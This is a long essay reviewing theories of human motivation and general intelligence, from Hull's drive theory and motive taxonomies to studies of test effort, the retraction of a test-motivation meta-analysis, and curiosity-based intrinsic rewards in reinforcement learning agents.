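Unlike Kanazawa, Chiappe and MacDonald describe a Pleistocene of rapid climate change. Drawing on work by Richard Potts and others, they argue that this change forced our ancestors to become flexible. Pollen from Europe shows that the land alternated between dense forest and cold, dry steppe over the past million years, and some swings between glacial and warm conditions took only decades. If they are right, brains should have grown most when the climate varied most, and according to Potts they did. Studies of birds and primates also link relatively large brains to innovation. In one of the more unusual foraging innovations, house sparrows learned to open a bus station's doors by triggering the automatic sensors.

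However, brain size and climate variability both increased over a long period, and any two rising trends will appear related. Many other mammals lived through the same changes without developing intelligence nearly as general as that of people. Koenigshofer also argues that a changing climate altered only the details of problems, because cause and effect worked as before.

Other researchers think the main problem was dealing with other people. A rival who learns to deceive creates a need to detect deception, which rewards better deception, so the problem never stays solved. This predicts that species living in larger groups will have larger brains, and primates with larger groups do tend to have a larger neocortex. But the correlation doesn't show which came first, since larger brains might make larger groups possible. The hypothesis also suggests that g should correlate with social skill.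 Kanazawa cites a study of 873 Dutch adults in which general and "emotional" intelligence correlated at only 0.08, though the test of emotional intelligence relied on self-reports.

Social life is not clearly one problem either. Cosmides and Tooby contrast exchanges with threats. An exchange requires both parties to agree, and one can cheat by taking the benefit without giving what was agreed in return. A threat requires no agreement, and the person making it can deceive by not carrying it out when the victim refuses, or by carrying it out even when the victim complies. A mechanism that detects only cheating in exchanges would miss both kinds of deception.

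A fourth proposal is that people evolved to learn from one another. A newcomer to the Arctic, for example, would do better to copy the locals' clothing than to design a coat from scratch. On this view, people should handle unfamiliar problems mostly by copying and reason much less on their own. Penke and colleagues consider specialised adaptations for social learning a more plausible response to novelty than Kanazawa's mechanism. Reader and Laland (2002) found that primates with relatively larger neocortices and striata (regions deep in the brain) copied others more often. They also innovated and used tools more often, so the finding doesn't single out copying as the cause. Copying also depends on earlier invention, since someone had to design the first coat. Reader and Laland's study counts somewhat against the social competition hypothesis too, because the frequency of social learning did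 not depend on group size.

These pressures could have acted together. Kaufman and colleagues suggest that larger groups and more complicated cultures made old rules of thumb less reliable, so selection favoured the ability to analyse causes in any complex, unpredictable situation. They concede that one could call this a single, very broad domain. *Domains, Brains and Evolution* notes that researchers have no agreed definition of "domain" and proposes defining it as an adaptive problem or a set of suitably related problems. By that definition, whether an ability is domain-general depends on how we group problems. Chiappe and MacDonald agree with Kanazawa that general intelligence evolved to deal with novelty, but they call it domain-general while he calls it domain-specific.

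### Why reproduction is not the shared motive

All these problems are alike in that solving them helped our ancestors leave descendants. This may seem to imply that everyone is ultimately trying to reproduce, and Kanazawa comes close to saying so when he describes intelligent people with few children as less effective at pursuing "the Darwinian goal of reproductive success".

But selection keeps or discards designs according to their reproductive success, and the designs needn't include any desire for it. Cosmides and Tooby point out that although every adaptation spread by increasing reproduction, its immediate function may have little to do with reproducing. People who liked sweet and fatty food got more calories and left more children, so the taste spread without anyone wanting descendants, and it persists even where sugar is cheap and harmful. If people wanted as many descendants as possible,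 men would compete to donate to sperm banks and few couples would use contraception.

A direct desire for reproductive success would also have been a poor guide for a hunter-gatherer. She would have had to estimate how sharing a meal with a cousin today would affect the number of her relatives' descendants generations later. She could act on hunger, fear, affection and jealousy immediately. Even people who choose to have large families usually do so out of love for children, religious duty or a wish for company in old age.

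## Do human motives reduce to one basic drive?

Clark Hull, the leading American learning theorist of the 1940s, thought that hunger and fear drew on a common source of energy, even though they feel like separate motives. In *Principles of Behavior* (1943), he proposed that lack of food, lack of water and pain all raise one general state, which he called drive, or D. Young and Brown explain in *Drives* that D strengthens whatever responses an animal is about to make, regardless of what it lacks. Separate signals, such as a dry mouth, strengthen only the responses that suit a particular need.

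In its simplest form, Hull's formula was

readiness to respond = habit strength × D

Suppose a rat in a box has a strong habit of pressing a lever (0.8) and a weak habit of scratching at the door (0.2). If its drive, D, is 10, its readiness to press is 8 and its readiness to scratch is 2. If D is 50, these rise to 40 and 10. If D is 0, the rat will do neither, however well it has learned them.

Hull also used drive to explain learning. He thought food is rewarding because it lowers drive, and that animals repeat whatever they were doing just before their drive fell. One quantity would then explain both why animals act and what they learn.

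A 1949 experiment by Wilse Webb seemed to support the idea of a general drive. He taught hungry rats to push a panel for food, then fed them but kept them short of water. The thirstier they were, the more they pushed, although the panel had never given them water. But thirsty rats eat less dry food, so Webb's rats may still have been hungry. Other theorists doubted that psychology needed the concept of drive. Edwin Guthrie argued that a full bladder is a persistent stimulus, and that calling it a drive adds nothing.

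### Rewards that met no need

Hull's account of reward fared worse. In 1950, Fred Sheffield and Thornton Roby found that hungry rats learned which arm of a maze held a solution of saccharin, which is sweet but has no calories. Hull had wavered over whether rewards work by meeting a bodily need or by reducing the sensations that the need causes, so a defender could say that the sweet taste briefly relieved the rats' hunger. This reply is harder to make about another of Sheffield's experiments. Male rats learned to run to a female even though the experimenters always separated the pair before the male could ejaculate, so the encounters presumably left the males more aroused than before.

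Neal Miller, who sympathised with Hull, and Marion Kessen compared milk that rats drank with milk delivered through a tube into the stomach. Rats learned to choose the side of a maze where they got milk whether they drank it or received it by tube, but they learned faster when they drank it. So relieving hunger can be rewarding without taste, but taste adds to the reward.

Harry Harlow and his colleagues left a mechanical puzzle, held together by several catches, in the cages of four rhesus monkeys for 12 days. The monkeys became good at taking it apart, even though they got no food for doing so. In 1953, Robert Butler showed that monkeys in a closed box would learn which of two coloured doors to push when the only reward was a look at the laboratory outside.

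James Olds and Peter Milner discovered in 1954 that rats would press a bar to send a weak electric current into certain parts of their brains. Young and Brown report that a hungry rat that received this stimulation on its way to food would stop there and leave the food. In 1962, David Margules and Olds found points in the hypothalamus where stimulation was rewarding and also made rats eat. If eating is a sign of hunger, the current rewarded the rats while making them hungrier, which counts against the idea that it imitates the brain's signal that a need has been met.

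Part of Hull's idea survived in a different form. In 1955, Donald Hebb pointed out that signals from the senses reach the cortex by two routes. A direct route carries information about what the animal is sensing, while a network in the brainstem spreads a diffuse signal that keeps the whole cortex alert. Hebb thought this arousal was a real, non-specific drive. But a person can be equally alert while playing chess and while running from a dog, so arousal can't explain why she does one rather than the other.

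### Competence as a replacement

Some psychologists tried to save Hull's theory by adding drives to explore and to handle objects. White (1959), in *Motivation reconsidered*, objected that these drives, unlike hunger, don't come from a shortage in the body and don't end with an act like eating, and that animals often explore most when they are fed and comfortable. He proposed a motive he called *effectance*, a tendency to deal with one's surroundings that is satisfied by feeling that one has an effect on them. A baby who discovers that kicking makes a rattle sound will kick again, harder and softer, and notice what happens. Over the years, such play makes the child competent.

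Effectance would help explain general intelligence, because a child who practises whatever she can't yet do will acquire many skills before she needs them. But White thought it was only one motive among several, and that it guided behaviour when hunger, fear and other urgent needs weren't pressing.

The need for competence was also hard to measure. An experimenter can make a rat hungry by withholding food for 22 hours, but there was no comparable way to deprive a child of competence. Susan Harter and her colleagues began to develop measures for schoolchildren only in the early 1970s. By then other psychologists had proposed needs for control, consistency and freedom, so competence became one more motive on a growing list rather than a replacement for the others. Jack Brehm used the need for freedom to explain why people often want a thing more after someone forbids it.

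### Three motives or fifteen?

In self-determination theory, Deci and Ryan (2000) consider three psychological needs essential for understanding what goals people pursue and why: competence, relatedness (closeness to other people) and autonomy (acting by one's own choice). They argue that these needs give goals their psychological force and also matter for development and well-being. The list leaves out hunger and sex because it covers only psychological needs.

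Aunger and Curtis (2013), in *The Anatomy of Motivation*, tried to deduce a complete list of human motives from evolutionary theory. They divided the tasks an animal faces into survival and reproduction, and reasoned that it can make progress on either by improving its body, its situation or its skills. This gave them eight needs, such as avoiding external threats. They then asked which problems each need poses for humans, and arrived at 15 motives: lust, hunger, comfort, fear, disgust, attract, love, nurture, create, hoard, affiliate, status, justice, curiosity and play.

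In 2005, Larry Bernard and colleagues also started from evolution, but they looked for a mental mechanism to match each type of selection, such as sexual selection or selection for helping those who help in return.

These lists would describe the same behaviour differently. If a teenager practises the guitar every evening, Deci and Ryan might attribute this to a need for competence, and to relatedness if she plays in a band. Aunger and Curtis would probably call it play, their name for the motive to learn new skills, though she might also want status or a boyfriend. Bernard and colleagues might ask whether musical skill attracts partners. All of these could be partly right, so observing that she practises isn't enough to favour any of the lists.

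### Why the lists disagree

Aunger and Curtis compared 20 of the best-known attempts to classify human motives. The longest, from 1923, listed 44 motives. Only five (affiliation, curiosity, self-assertion, sex and nurture) appeared in most of the lists, and about a third of all the motives appeared in just one.

Some of the disagreement comes from the methods. Many researchers ask people about their feelings and group the answers statistically, but people may be unaware of some of their motives. Others start with words for motives, but English words may not match the divisions in the mind. Researchers also use the same word to mean different things. *Navigating Motivation* gives definitions of a power motive that include wanting to have an impact, to be strong, to influence others and to control events. A weightlifter might want to be strong, while a teacher might want to influence others.

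Many lists of drives also rest on circular reasoning. A psychologist sees people fight, attributes this to an aggression drive, and then cites the fighting as proof that the drive exists. To avoid this, the psychologist has to use the proposed drive to predict something else, such as when people will stop fighting or what they will do if they can't fight.

Starting from evolution avoids some of these problems but leaves open how finely to divide an animal's needs. Aunger and Curtis count seeking food, water and oxygen as one motive, hunger. But a drowning man doesn't want food, and a researcher who separated the three would get 17 motives instead of 15 from the same argument. Aunger and Curtis also exclude reflexes and long-term plans by definition, so they don't count saving for retirement as motivated behaviour in itself, though motives may lie behind it.

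In *Psychometric Analysis of a Postulated Set of Evolved Human Motives*, Aunger, Foster and Curtis (2021) tested the list on 510 people in the UK. Participants rated how far they agreed with 150 statements, ten for each motive, such as "I enjoy shopping for food". If the list is right, answers about the same motive should go together in a predicted pattern. The researchers measured how well the answers fit that pattern using two indices, CFI (which should be at least 0.9) and RMSEA (which should be at most 0.08).

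| Version of the questionnaire | CFI | RMSEA |
|---|---:|---:|
| 15 motives, ten statements each | 0.317 | 0.138 |
| 14 motives, without comfort | 0.736 | 0.088 |
| 14 motives, best three statements each | 0.866 | 0.063 |

Aunger and colleagues conclude that 14 of the motives are distinct, but even the final version of their model falls short of their own standard for the comparative fit index (CFI). The test also favored the model, because they chose the best statements using the same people's answers. Some of the motives are hard to tell apart. Curiosity and play correlated at 0.87, and attract and status at 0.82. A later network analysis, also based on 510 UK residents and 150 statements, reports all 15 motives, according to its abstract in Neuroscience News. The number of motives can therefore depend on the statistical method.

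A motive, like the general factor in test scores, can show up in a factor analysis only if people differ in it. Comfort didn't emerge as a factor, and the statements most closely tied to it were about laziness, such as having a lie-in. But everyone might dislike freezing equally, so this isn't evidence that people lack a motive to get out of the cold.

Broad motives might contain narrower ones, which would reconcile some of the lists. *Toward a comprehensive taxonomy of human motives* notes that Daphne Bugental's list of five social motives, which includes attachment, mating and reciprocity, doesn't specify such a hierarchy. But even a good hierarchy would not show that there is one basic drive, because motives can be grouped under one heading without having a common source.

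### Reward as a return towards balance

The best modern case for a single drive returns to Hull's idea that rewards restore the body's balance. Rats whose adrenal glands have been removed lose salt in their urine and die within 10 to 15 days. Curt Richter found that if these rats could drink salty water, they drank several times the normal amount and survived, so their behaviour helped keep their bodies stable.

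In 2014, Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin combined this idea with reinforcement learning. In *homeostatic reinforcement learning*, the body has a preferred level, or set point, for each of several quantities, such as glucose, water and temperature. Drive is the body's overall distance from these set points:

D = (|h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂* − h₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

Here h₁ is the current level of the first quantity, h₁* is its set point, and n and m are numbers that control how drive grows with distance. The reward for an action is the amount by which it reduces drive:

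r = D(before) − D(after)

Suppose an animal is 4 units short of food and 3 short of water, and that n and m are both 2, which makes D an ordinary straight-line distance. D is then √(16 + 9) = 5. A meal of 4 units reduces D to 3, for a reward of 2. A drink of 3 units would instead reduce D from 5 to 4, for a reward of only 1, so the animal should eat first. After the meal, the same drink reduces D from 3 to 0, for a reward of 3. If the animal then eats 2 units more than it needs, D rises from 0 to 2, for a reward of −2.

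If the animal had not been thirsty, the meal would have been worth 4 instead of 2. So thirst lowers the value of food in this model, whereas Hull's general drive should make a thirsty animal respond more strongly for food. The newer model fits the fact that thirsty rats eat less. With n greater than m, it also makes each bite worth more to a hungrier animal.

Keramati and Gutkin showed that maximising this reward is the same as keeping the body stable, provided that the animal discounts later rewards. If the discount factor is γ, and D₀, D₁, D₂ and so on are the levels of drive at successive steps, the total discounted reward works out as

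D₀ − (1 − γ) × (D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The animal can't change D₀, so it gets the most reward by keeping all the later distances small. Without discounting, total reward would depend only on the first and last distances, and an animal could spend years starving without reducing that total if it recovered at the end.

The model also explains why saccharin is rewarding. Food takes time to change the body, so the animal has to estimate from the taste how much good a mouthful will do. Sweetness usually means calories, so the animal overestimates the benefit of saccharin, which has none. For the same reason, milk delivered straight to the stomach should be less rewarding than milk the animal can taste, as Miller and Kessen found.

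This theory is much better than Hull's, but D still contains several drives, as any single reward that adjusts for both hunger and thirst must. Richter's rats wanted salt specifically, and deleting the water term from the formula would make the animal stop valuing water but keep eating.

Harlow's monkeys are also a problem for the theory, because it isn't clear which bodily quantity a puzzle brings closer to its set point. A theorist could add a set point for new information, but this would only redescribe the monkeys' behaviour unless it led to further predictions. Adding set points for friendship or justice would have the same problem.

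### One scale for comparing wants

People often have to choose between things that satisfy different motives, such as a meal and a concert ticket. A simple way to do this would be to value everything on a single scale, which neuroscientists call a *common currency*.

In 2006, Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad recorded from neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, while monkeys chose between juices. If a monkey was as likely to choose one drop of juice A as three drops of juice B, the researchers could treat those amounts as equal in value. Some neurons fired according to the value of the juice the monkey chose, whichever kind it was. In 2009, Vikram Chib and colleagues scanned people's brains as they made choices involving snacks, money and small consumer goods. Activity in part of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low in the front of the brain near the midline, rose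 with the value of all three. In 2013, Oscar Bartra and colleagues analyzed 206 brain-imaging studies and found that this region and the striatum consistently respond to the value of both money and other rewards.

Overlap in a brain scan doesn't establish that the same neurons respond to different rewards. The smallest area a scan can distinguish contains many thousands of neurons, so separate groups for food and money could lie side by side within it. In 2013, Daniel McNamee and colleagues looked for finer patterns. They found one area where the pattern for value was similar across food, money and goods, but also neighbouring areas where the patterns for some kinds of reward were distinct.

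Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv went further in 2021, arguing that the brain may not calculate values at all. Activity that seems to represent value, they argued, may reflect other things that vary with it, such as attention or preparation to act. People can also choose consistently without a scale of value. Someone who always picks the nearest restaurant, and the cheaper one if two are equally near, never has to work out how much any meal is worth to her, though an economist could still assign numbers to her choices afterwards.

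Even if motives can be compared on a common scale, they can still be for different things. Carl Warden measured several drives on one scale long before brain imaging, by counting how often rats would cross an electrified grille to reach food, water or a mate. A rat might cross as often for water as for food, but food would not have quenched its thirst. A common scale would be useful mainly to an animal with many motives, which could use it to divide its time sensibly among them.

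### Are broad motives causes or labels?

Murayama and Jach (2025), in *A critique of motivation constructs to explain higher-order behavior*, question whether broad motives cause behaviour. Saying that people explore because they have a need for competence doesn't explain what this need is or how it produces exploration, a difficulty they call the *black-box problem*. They think such explanations are persuasive partly because they sound like explanations that appeal to hunger, which has known causes in the body.

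They propose to explain competence by smaller processes instead. Suppose a girl notices that she doesn't know why the moon changes shape. If she expects the answer to be rewarding, she looks it up, and the pleasure of finding out makes her value similar information more. What she learns also reveals new gaps, such as why eclipses don't happen every month, so she keeps going. Together, these steps produce a regular pattern that an observer would label a need for mastery, though none of the steps contains such a need.

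This would explain why motives are so hard to define. Suppose researchers want to know whether satisfying the need for competence improves mathematics results. Self-esteem might be a separate influence or part of the need itself, and they can't decide whether to adjust for it without knowing what the need consists of. The same idea would explain why questionnaires and experimental tasks meant to measure the same motive often give different results, since they may measure different steps in the process.

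Murayama and Jach accept that motives are useful for prediction. A supposed need for competence, for example, can predict behaviour that nobody has yet observed, so unlike Aunger and Curtis, they don't regard circularity as the main problem. They also largely exempt hunger's effect on what an animal values from their criticism, because hunger can raise the value of food without itself starting any action.

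*Motivational constructs: Real, causally powerful, not psychologically constructed*, one of 25 commentaries published with the article, defends the view that Murayama and Jach reject. One consideration in its favour is that something made of smaller parts can still be a cause. The temperature of water in a pan depends entirely on how its molecules move, but an egg in the pan still cooks because the water is hot.

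We can also test whether a broad motive is more than a label by checking whether satisfying it in one way reduces the desire to satisfy it in others. People who have enough close relationships tend to be less interested in forming new ones. If making a friend at work reduces a man's wish to join a choir, the two probably satisfy something in common, and "need to belong" is a reasonable name for it. The same test counts against a single basic drive. If all motives came from one drive, satisfying any of them should weaken all the others, but a large dinner doesn't satisfy someone's curiosity about how a novel ends, even though it may make her too sleepy to read.

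Another commentary, *Motivational whack-a-mole: Foundational boxes cannot be unpacked*, challenges the idea that one can explain motives away. In Murayama and Jach's account, the girl who reads about the moon has no need for competence, but she does seek rewarding information, which looks like a narrower motive. They concede this, and say that motive-like ideas will remain until we understand the biology that produces behaviour, though the motives should become narrower at each stage. They also don't claim that every broad motive comes from the same process. Their account of information-seeking doesn't explain the need to belong, which they tentatively attribute to a different reward, pleasant contact with other people.

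A third commentary, *Human motivation is organized hierarchically, from proximal (means) to ultimate (ends)*, raises the possibility that motives which look different are means to the same end. Some certainly are. People want an *instrumental goal* because it helps them get something else, and a *final goal* for its own sake. A man may work for money, and want the money so that his children will have a home. Every such chain of reasons has to end somewhere, but they don't necessarily all end in the same place, since the same man may play the piano just because he likes to.

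## Do differences in motivation explain differences in ability?

In *Genes, Drives, and Intellect*, the psychologist Keith Hayes (1962) proposed that differences in intelligence arise from differences in motivation, much as someone who likes playing the piano becomes better at it than someone who owns a piano but never plays. He thought that intelligence, as we observe it, is "nothing more than an accumulation of learned facts and skills", and that people inherit tendencies to do things that teach them something. He called these tendencies *experience-producing drives*.

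Unlike Hull's drive, an experience-producing drive can start without a shortage in the body. Hayes also didn't think a person had to enjoy the activity or expect anything from it. Bouchard and Johnson (2020), in *Keith Hayes' Experience-Producing Drives*, defend the theory and extend it to personality, interests and values. In their example, someone with a drive to construct things might become a carpenter, an engineer, a sculptor or a chef, depending on what her surroundings offer and encourage. They also stress Hayes's distinction between exposure and experience. For example, if two sisters grow up with the same books and only one reads them, only she learns from them.

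### How motives could produce a general factor

Hayes assumed that people don't differ in their capacity to learn, and admitted that this assumption was bold and hard to test. If it is true, all differences in ability come from differences in motives and opportunities.

Suppose two children, Ana and Ben, learn equally fast, but Ana spends four hours a day on things that teach her something and Ben spends two. After ten years, Ana has had 14,600 hours of such experience and Ben 7,300. If they both divide their time evenly between words, numbers and shapes, Ana will do better on tests of all three. In a large group of children who differed only in how much time they spent this way, test scores would correlate and a general factor would appear, even though no child had more general ability than another.

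Differences in motivation can explain why abilities correlate positively only if some children seek more experience overall. If all children spent the same number of hours learning and differed only in their favourite subjects, an extra hour on one subject would mean an hour less on the others. Ten equally variable abilities would then correlate at an average of −0.11. Hayes's theory avoids this problem because he thought the brightest children's drives lead them to engage with a wider range of things, more often and more intensely. He also thought a strong drive in one area, combined with an aversion to most others, could produce a savant, who is brilliant at one thing and poor at nearly everything else.

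If Hayes was right, g would be evidence about people's motives but not about how they learn, because a capacity everyone has equally can't contribute to g.

Hayes thought there were many basic drives rather than one, some of them active only at certain ages, and he didn't try to list them. Bouchard made a list in 2016 by analysing 58 scales of personality, interests, attitudes, work motivation and values. He found 12 factors, and he and Johnson interpret 11 of them as drives, including power, altruism, rationality and a need for stimulation. They call the list a work in progress. The analysis didn't test whether these motives had made anyone more able.

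### Twins, age and curiosity

If people inherit their drives, identical twins who grow up in different homes should seek out similar experiences and end up with similar abilities. They do tend to have similar abilities. Researchers on the Minnesota Study of Twins Reared Apart estimated that genetic differences accounted for 67 to 79% of the variation in nearly every ability they measured, but only 33% for one memory factor. In 1990 Bouchard and his colleagues on that study credited Hayes with a plausible explanation, that genes affect the mind largely by influencing what a child experiences. Bouchard and Johnson add that the IQs of unrelated people who grew up in the same home are almost uncorrelated in adulthood, so living among the same books and conversations seems to have little lasting effect by itself.

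Inherited differences in learning speed would also produce both of these results. Critics of the twin studies argue that separated twins can resemble each other for reasons other than their genes.

Evidence about age has the same problem. As children grow up, genetic differences account for more of the variation in their IQ, and differences between families account for less. Hayes's theory can explain this, because a toddler's parents choose most of what she does, while a teenager chooses much of it herself and has had years to act on her drives. But Bouchard and Johnson acknowledge that genes might instead affect ability directly, with effects that grow over time, or that the trend might come from faulty assumptions in how researchers estimate genetic influence.

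They also think the theory fits the finding that IQ gains from educational programmes usually disappear after the programmes end, presumably because the children go back to following their own drives. This support is weaker than it seems, because if intelligence is an accumulation of facts and skills, children should keep what a programme taught them. The theory needs a further assumption, perhaps that children forget skills they don't use or that other children catch up.

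Hayes's more distinctive prediction about curiosity was that a test of a child's motivation might reveal more of her intellectual potential than a test of her past achievement. Bouchard and Johnson say that few studies have tested this idea, and that the most rigorous of the relatively recent ones is a 2002 study by Raine and colleagues. The researchers measured how much children in Mauritius sought stimulation at age 3, and then their intelligence at age 11.

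Stimulation seeking correlated at 0.25 with IQ eight years later, so a child one standard deviation above average in stimulation seeking would be expected to score nearly 4 IQ points above average. Stimulation seeking accounted for only about 6% of the differences in intelligence, but early IQ was only slightly more predictive, correlating with later IQ at 0.30. Physical exploration was the most predictive part of the stimulation-seeking measure (0.24), ahead of sociability (0.19), talking (0.15) and active social play (0.15).

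This is encouraging for Hayes, especially because Raine and colleagues tested and rejected many alternative explanations. But a toddler who learns quickly may explore more because she gets more out of it, so ability could come first. The researchers apparently didn't measure stimulation seeking again at 11, so it's hard to know whether the drives lasted through the years when they were supposed to be improving the children's abilities. Stimulation seeking is also much broader than intellectual curiosity, since a sociable three-year-old scores high on it even if she has no interest in how things work.

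The weakest part of the theory is the assumption that everyone learns equally well. Bouchard and Johnson cite evidence that genes influence how people acquire fears and motor skills, and that researchers can breed fruit flies for learning ability. Genes also influence eyelid conditioning, in which a person comes to blink at a signal that predicts a puff of air. Curiosity seems unlikely to explain differences in this kind of learning. These findings don't show how much differences in learning capacity contribute to IQ, but they make it unlikely that motives explain all differences in ability.

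Bouchard and Johnson suggest that drive and capacity may multiply each other. Someone who practises twice as many hours and learns twice as much per hour would then learn four times as much, which might help explain why a few people produce far more creative work than others.

### Can trying harder raise a score?

The drives Hayes describes affect ability slowly, by changing what a person learns over many years. Motivation could also affect a test score within minutes, for example if a bored girl skips questions she could have answered.

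Duckworth, Quinn and colleagues (2011), in *Role of test motivation in intelligence testing*, seemed to show that motivation has a large effect on IQ scores. They combined experiments on 46 samples, totalling 2,008 participants, that compared scores with and without a material reward for doing well. Rewards raised scores by an average of 0.64 standard deviations, or 9.6 IQ points. The average gain was 0.94 standard deviations in samples with below-average IQs and 0.26 in the others. Large rewards raised scores by 1.63 standard deviations and small ones by 0.16.

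Some of the data on this question were almost certainly fake. In a 1978 paper, Stephen Breuning and William Zella reported that record albums, portable radios and tickets to sporting events had raised the IQ scores of high school students in special education classes. A 1987 government investigation found that Breuning had fabricated results in ten other articles. The journal retracted the 1978 paper in December 2024. Zella, who had only analysed the data, agreed that the study probably never happened, according to Retraction Watch's *More than three decades after misconduct ruling, researcher’s IQ test paper is retracted* (2025).

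Russell Warne, the psychologist who asked the journals to act, reports in *The Impact of Motivation on IQ* (2025) that Breuning's data made up almost a quarter of the total in the 2011 analysis. Warne is also chief scientist at a company that offers an IQ test. When Duckworth and her co-authors removed Breuning's data, the effect fell from 0.64 to 0.47.

They then found strong signs of publication bias, which arises when journals publish small studies with impressive results but not similar studies that found no effect. All four of their tests detected it, up from one in 2011. They corrected for it with trim-and-fill, a method that estimates how many studies are missing and adds them back in. The effect shrank to 0.16, or 2.4 IQ points, and was no longer statistically significant. Duckworth and her co-authors retracted the paper in May 2025 (Retraction Watch, *IQ study retracted in fallout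 from decades-old misconduct report*, 2025).

The retracted paper also contained a second study, which these problems didn't affect. Observers watched 15-minute videos of 251 boys taking an IQ test and rated how hard each boy was trying. IQ scores alone explained 5.0% of the differences in whether the boys later had jobs. After Duckworth and colleagues separated out the traits behind test motivation, intelligence explained only 1.6%. For school performance, the figure fell proportionally much less, from 40.1% to 31.0%. But a boy who finds the questions easy may also look more motivated, so the ratings may partly reflect ability.

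### Newer experiments on effort

In 2022 Timothy Bates and Gilles Gignac reported three randomised experiments that offered adults money for better scores. Across all 1,201 participants, the money raised scores by 0.166 standard deviations, or about 2.5 IQ points, close to Duckworth's corrected estimate. Larger payments didn't raise scores more than smaller ones. None of the three results was statistically significant on its own, but a real effect of this size could easily go undetected in an experiment with about 400 people. An earlier experiment, *A moderate financial incentive can increase effort*, tested 99 adults with and without payment. They reported more effort when they were paid, but their scores did not rise significantly.

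Bates and Gignac also found that, among 3,007 people, those who reported trying harder scored somewhat better (a correlation of about 0.28). Bates later tested whether people simply infer how hard they tried from how well they think they did. He asked 393 adults how hard they intended to try before they took a short reasoning test, and how hard they had tried after it. Their scores correlated at 0.24 with the effort they reported afterwards, but hardly at all (0.03) with the effort they had intended.

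He followed this with two experiments on payment, one with 500 adults and one with 1,237. Everyone took a ten-question test about folded paper. Half then learned they would get £2 if they beat their first score by at least one question. All participants said how hard they intended to try, then took a second version of the test. In both experiments the offer raised intended effort, but this increase had no detectable effect on scores.

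Bates estimated the effect of effort itself with a method that amounts to a division:

effect of effort on scores = (effect of payment on scores) / (effect of payment on effort)

For example, if payment raised effort by 0.3 standard deviations and scores by 0.06, one standard deviation of extra effort would raise scores by 0.2. The method assumes that payment affects scores only through effort. Because it divides the change in scores by the change in effort, a small change in effort also magnifies any uncertainty about the scores. The estimate was 0.04 in the first experiment and 0.27 in the second, where the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.07 to 0.62. Bates concluded that effort has little or no effect, but the second experiment is also compatible with a substantial one.

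Harrison, Ross and Swarthout (2026), in *Gender, confidence, and the mismeasure of intelligence, competitiveness, and literacy*, argue that payment matters for a reason other than extra effort. An ordinary test gives the same mark for an answer whether the person is sure of it or guessing. They measured people's confidence in their answers and paid them to report it truthfully, and both changes affected measured intelligence, particularly for women. This shows that the way a test rewards people can change what it measures.

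### What the experiments leave open

Effort during testing is probably not a major cause of g, at least among adults who volunteer for research. If the whole 0.28 correlation between self-reported effort and test scores came from effort raising scores, and each person tried equally hard on every test, effort would add only 0.28 × 0.28, or about 0.08, to the correlation between any two tests. Correlations between mental tests are usually several times larger. The true contribution could be somewhat higher because self-reports measure effort imperfectly, but some of the 0.28 probably comes from people judging their effort by their performance.

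The results may not apply to a child who sees no point in the test, or to anyone who answers at random to get it over with. Volunteers may already be trying nearly as hard as they can, in which case offering them £2 would do little to improve their scores.

None of this counts against Hayes. If intelligence consists of skills that people build up over years, a payment offered just before a test shouldn't give them those skills. Someone who has never studied French can't translate a page of it just because she is offered a prize, but she might have learned French if she had wanted to for the past ten years.

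A better test of Hayes's theory would follow pairs of identical twins from early childhood and measure their curiosity and abilities every year. If the more curious twin in each pair later moved ahead on many kinds of test, inherited learning capacity would be an unlikely explanation, because the twins have the same genes. The yearly measurements would also show whether the difference in curiosity came before the difference in ability.

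## Can curiosity, control or avoiding surprise serve as a drive for every task?

Measuring twins' curiosity every year would require a definition of curiosity. AI researchers have already written several, because a reinforcement learner can pursue only what reaches it as a number. They call a reward *extrinsic* if it comes from an outside task, such as the score in a game, and *intrinsic* if the agent calculates it from its own learning or control. Many agents use both:

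total reward = extrinsic reward + β × intrinsic reward

where β sets how much the intrinsic part counts. Intrinsic rewards are natural candidates for a drive behind every task, because the agent can calculate them without knowing what the task is.

### Curiosity as surprise

The simplest version of curiosity rewards an agent for failing to predict what happens next:

r = −log₂ p(what happened, given the situation and the action)

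A curious agent is rewarded for prediction error, the same quantity that training a language model reduces. As the agent gets to know a place, its predictions improve and the reward shrinks, so it moves on.

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, trained agents on this reward alone in 54 environments, including 48 Atari games, Super Mario Bros. and simulated robots. The researchers hid both the score and the signal that a game had ended. They hid the second because an agent can do well at some games just by keeping the game from ending. The agents still outscored random play in 70 to 75% of the Atari games, depending on how they represented the screen. One got through 11 levels of Mario. When agents controlled both paddles in Pong, their rallies grew so long that they broke the game's software.

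In Breakout, the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. Every missing brick makes the pattern more complicated and the next bounce harder to predict, so a curious agent keeps hitting bricks. It also tries not to lose, because a new game starts with a full wall it has seen many times.

Burda and colleagues suggest that curiosity works in games partly because designers arrange novelties to lead players through them. Seeking novelty then often earns points too. Where it doesn't, as in Atlantis and Ice Hockey, a curious agent can do worse than one that acts at random. Few ordinary tasks offer a steady supply of surprises, and someone who does a tax return only for its novelty probably won't finish it.

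Curiosity can still help an agent that has another goal. In a nine-room maze with a reward only in the last room, agents trained on that reward alone never found it. Agents that were also curious usually learned to reach it every time. The researchers then added a television that the agents could switch to a random channel. This slowed learning drastically, because the television kept surprising the agents however long they watched. Researchers call this the *noisy-TV problem*.

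Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, prove that for an ideal predictor

expected surprise = information gained about how the world works + unpredictable noise

Suppose a slot machine pays out on either 90% or 10% of pulls, with both equally likely. The first pull brings an average of 1 bit of surprise, of which 0.53 bits are information about the machine and 0.47 are noise. After many pulls, almost nothing is left to learn, but each pull still brings about 0.47 bits of surprise, so an agent rewarded for surprise has a reason to keep playing. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds that an intrinsic reward that never fades can also distort what an agent learns about its main task.

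### Curiosity as learning progress

In 1991 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding the agent for a fall in its errors instead of the errors themselves:

learning progress = error before learning − error after learning

Suppose an agent spends an hour on each of three activities:

| Activity | Error before | Error after | Learning progress |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A puzzle it has already solved | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
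| Watching static | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Juggling | 3 | 2 | 1 |

An agent rewarded for surprise will keep watching television static, because it can never predict what comes next. If it is rewarded for learning progress instead, it will practise a skill such as juggling until it stops improving. In 2007, Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and colleagues built an agent of this second kind, which looked for situations in which its prediction errors were expected to fall.

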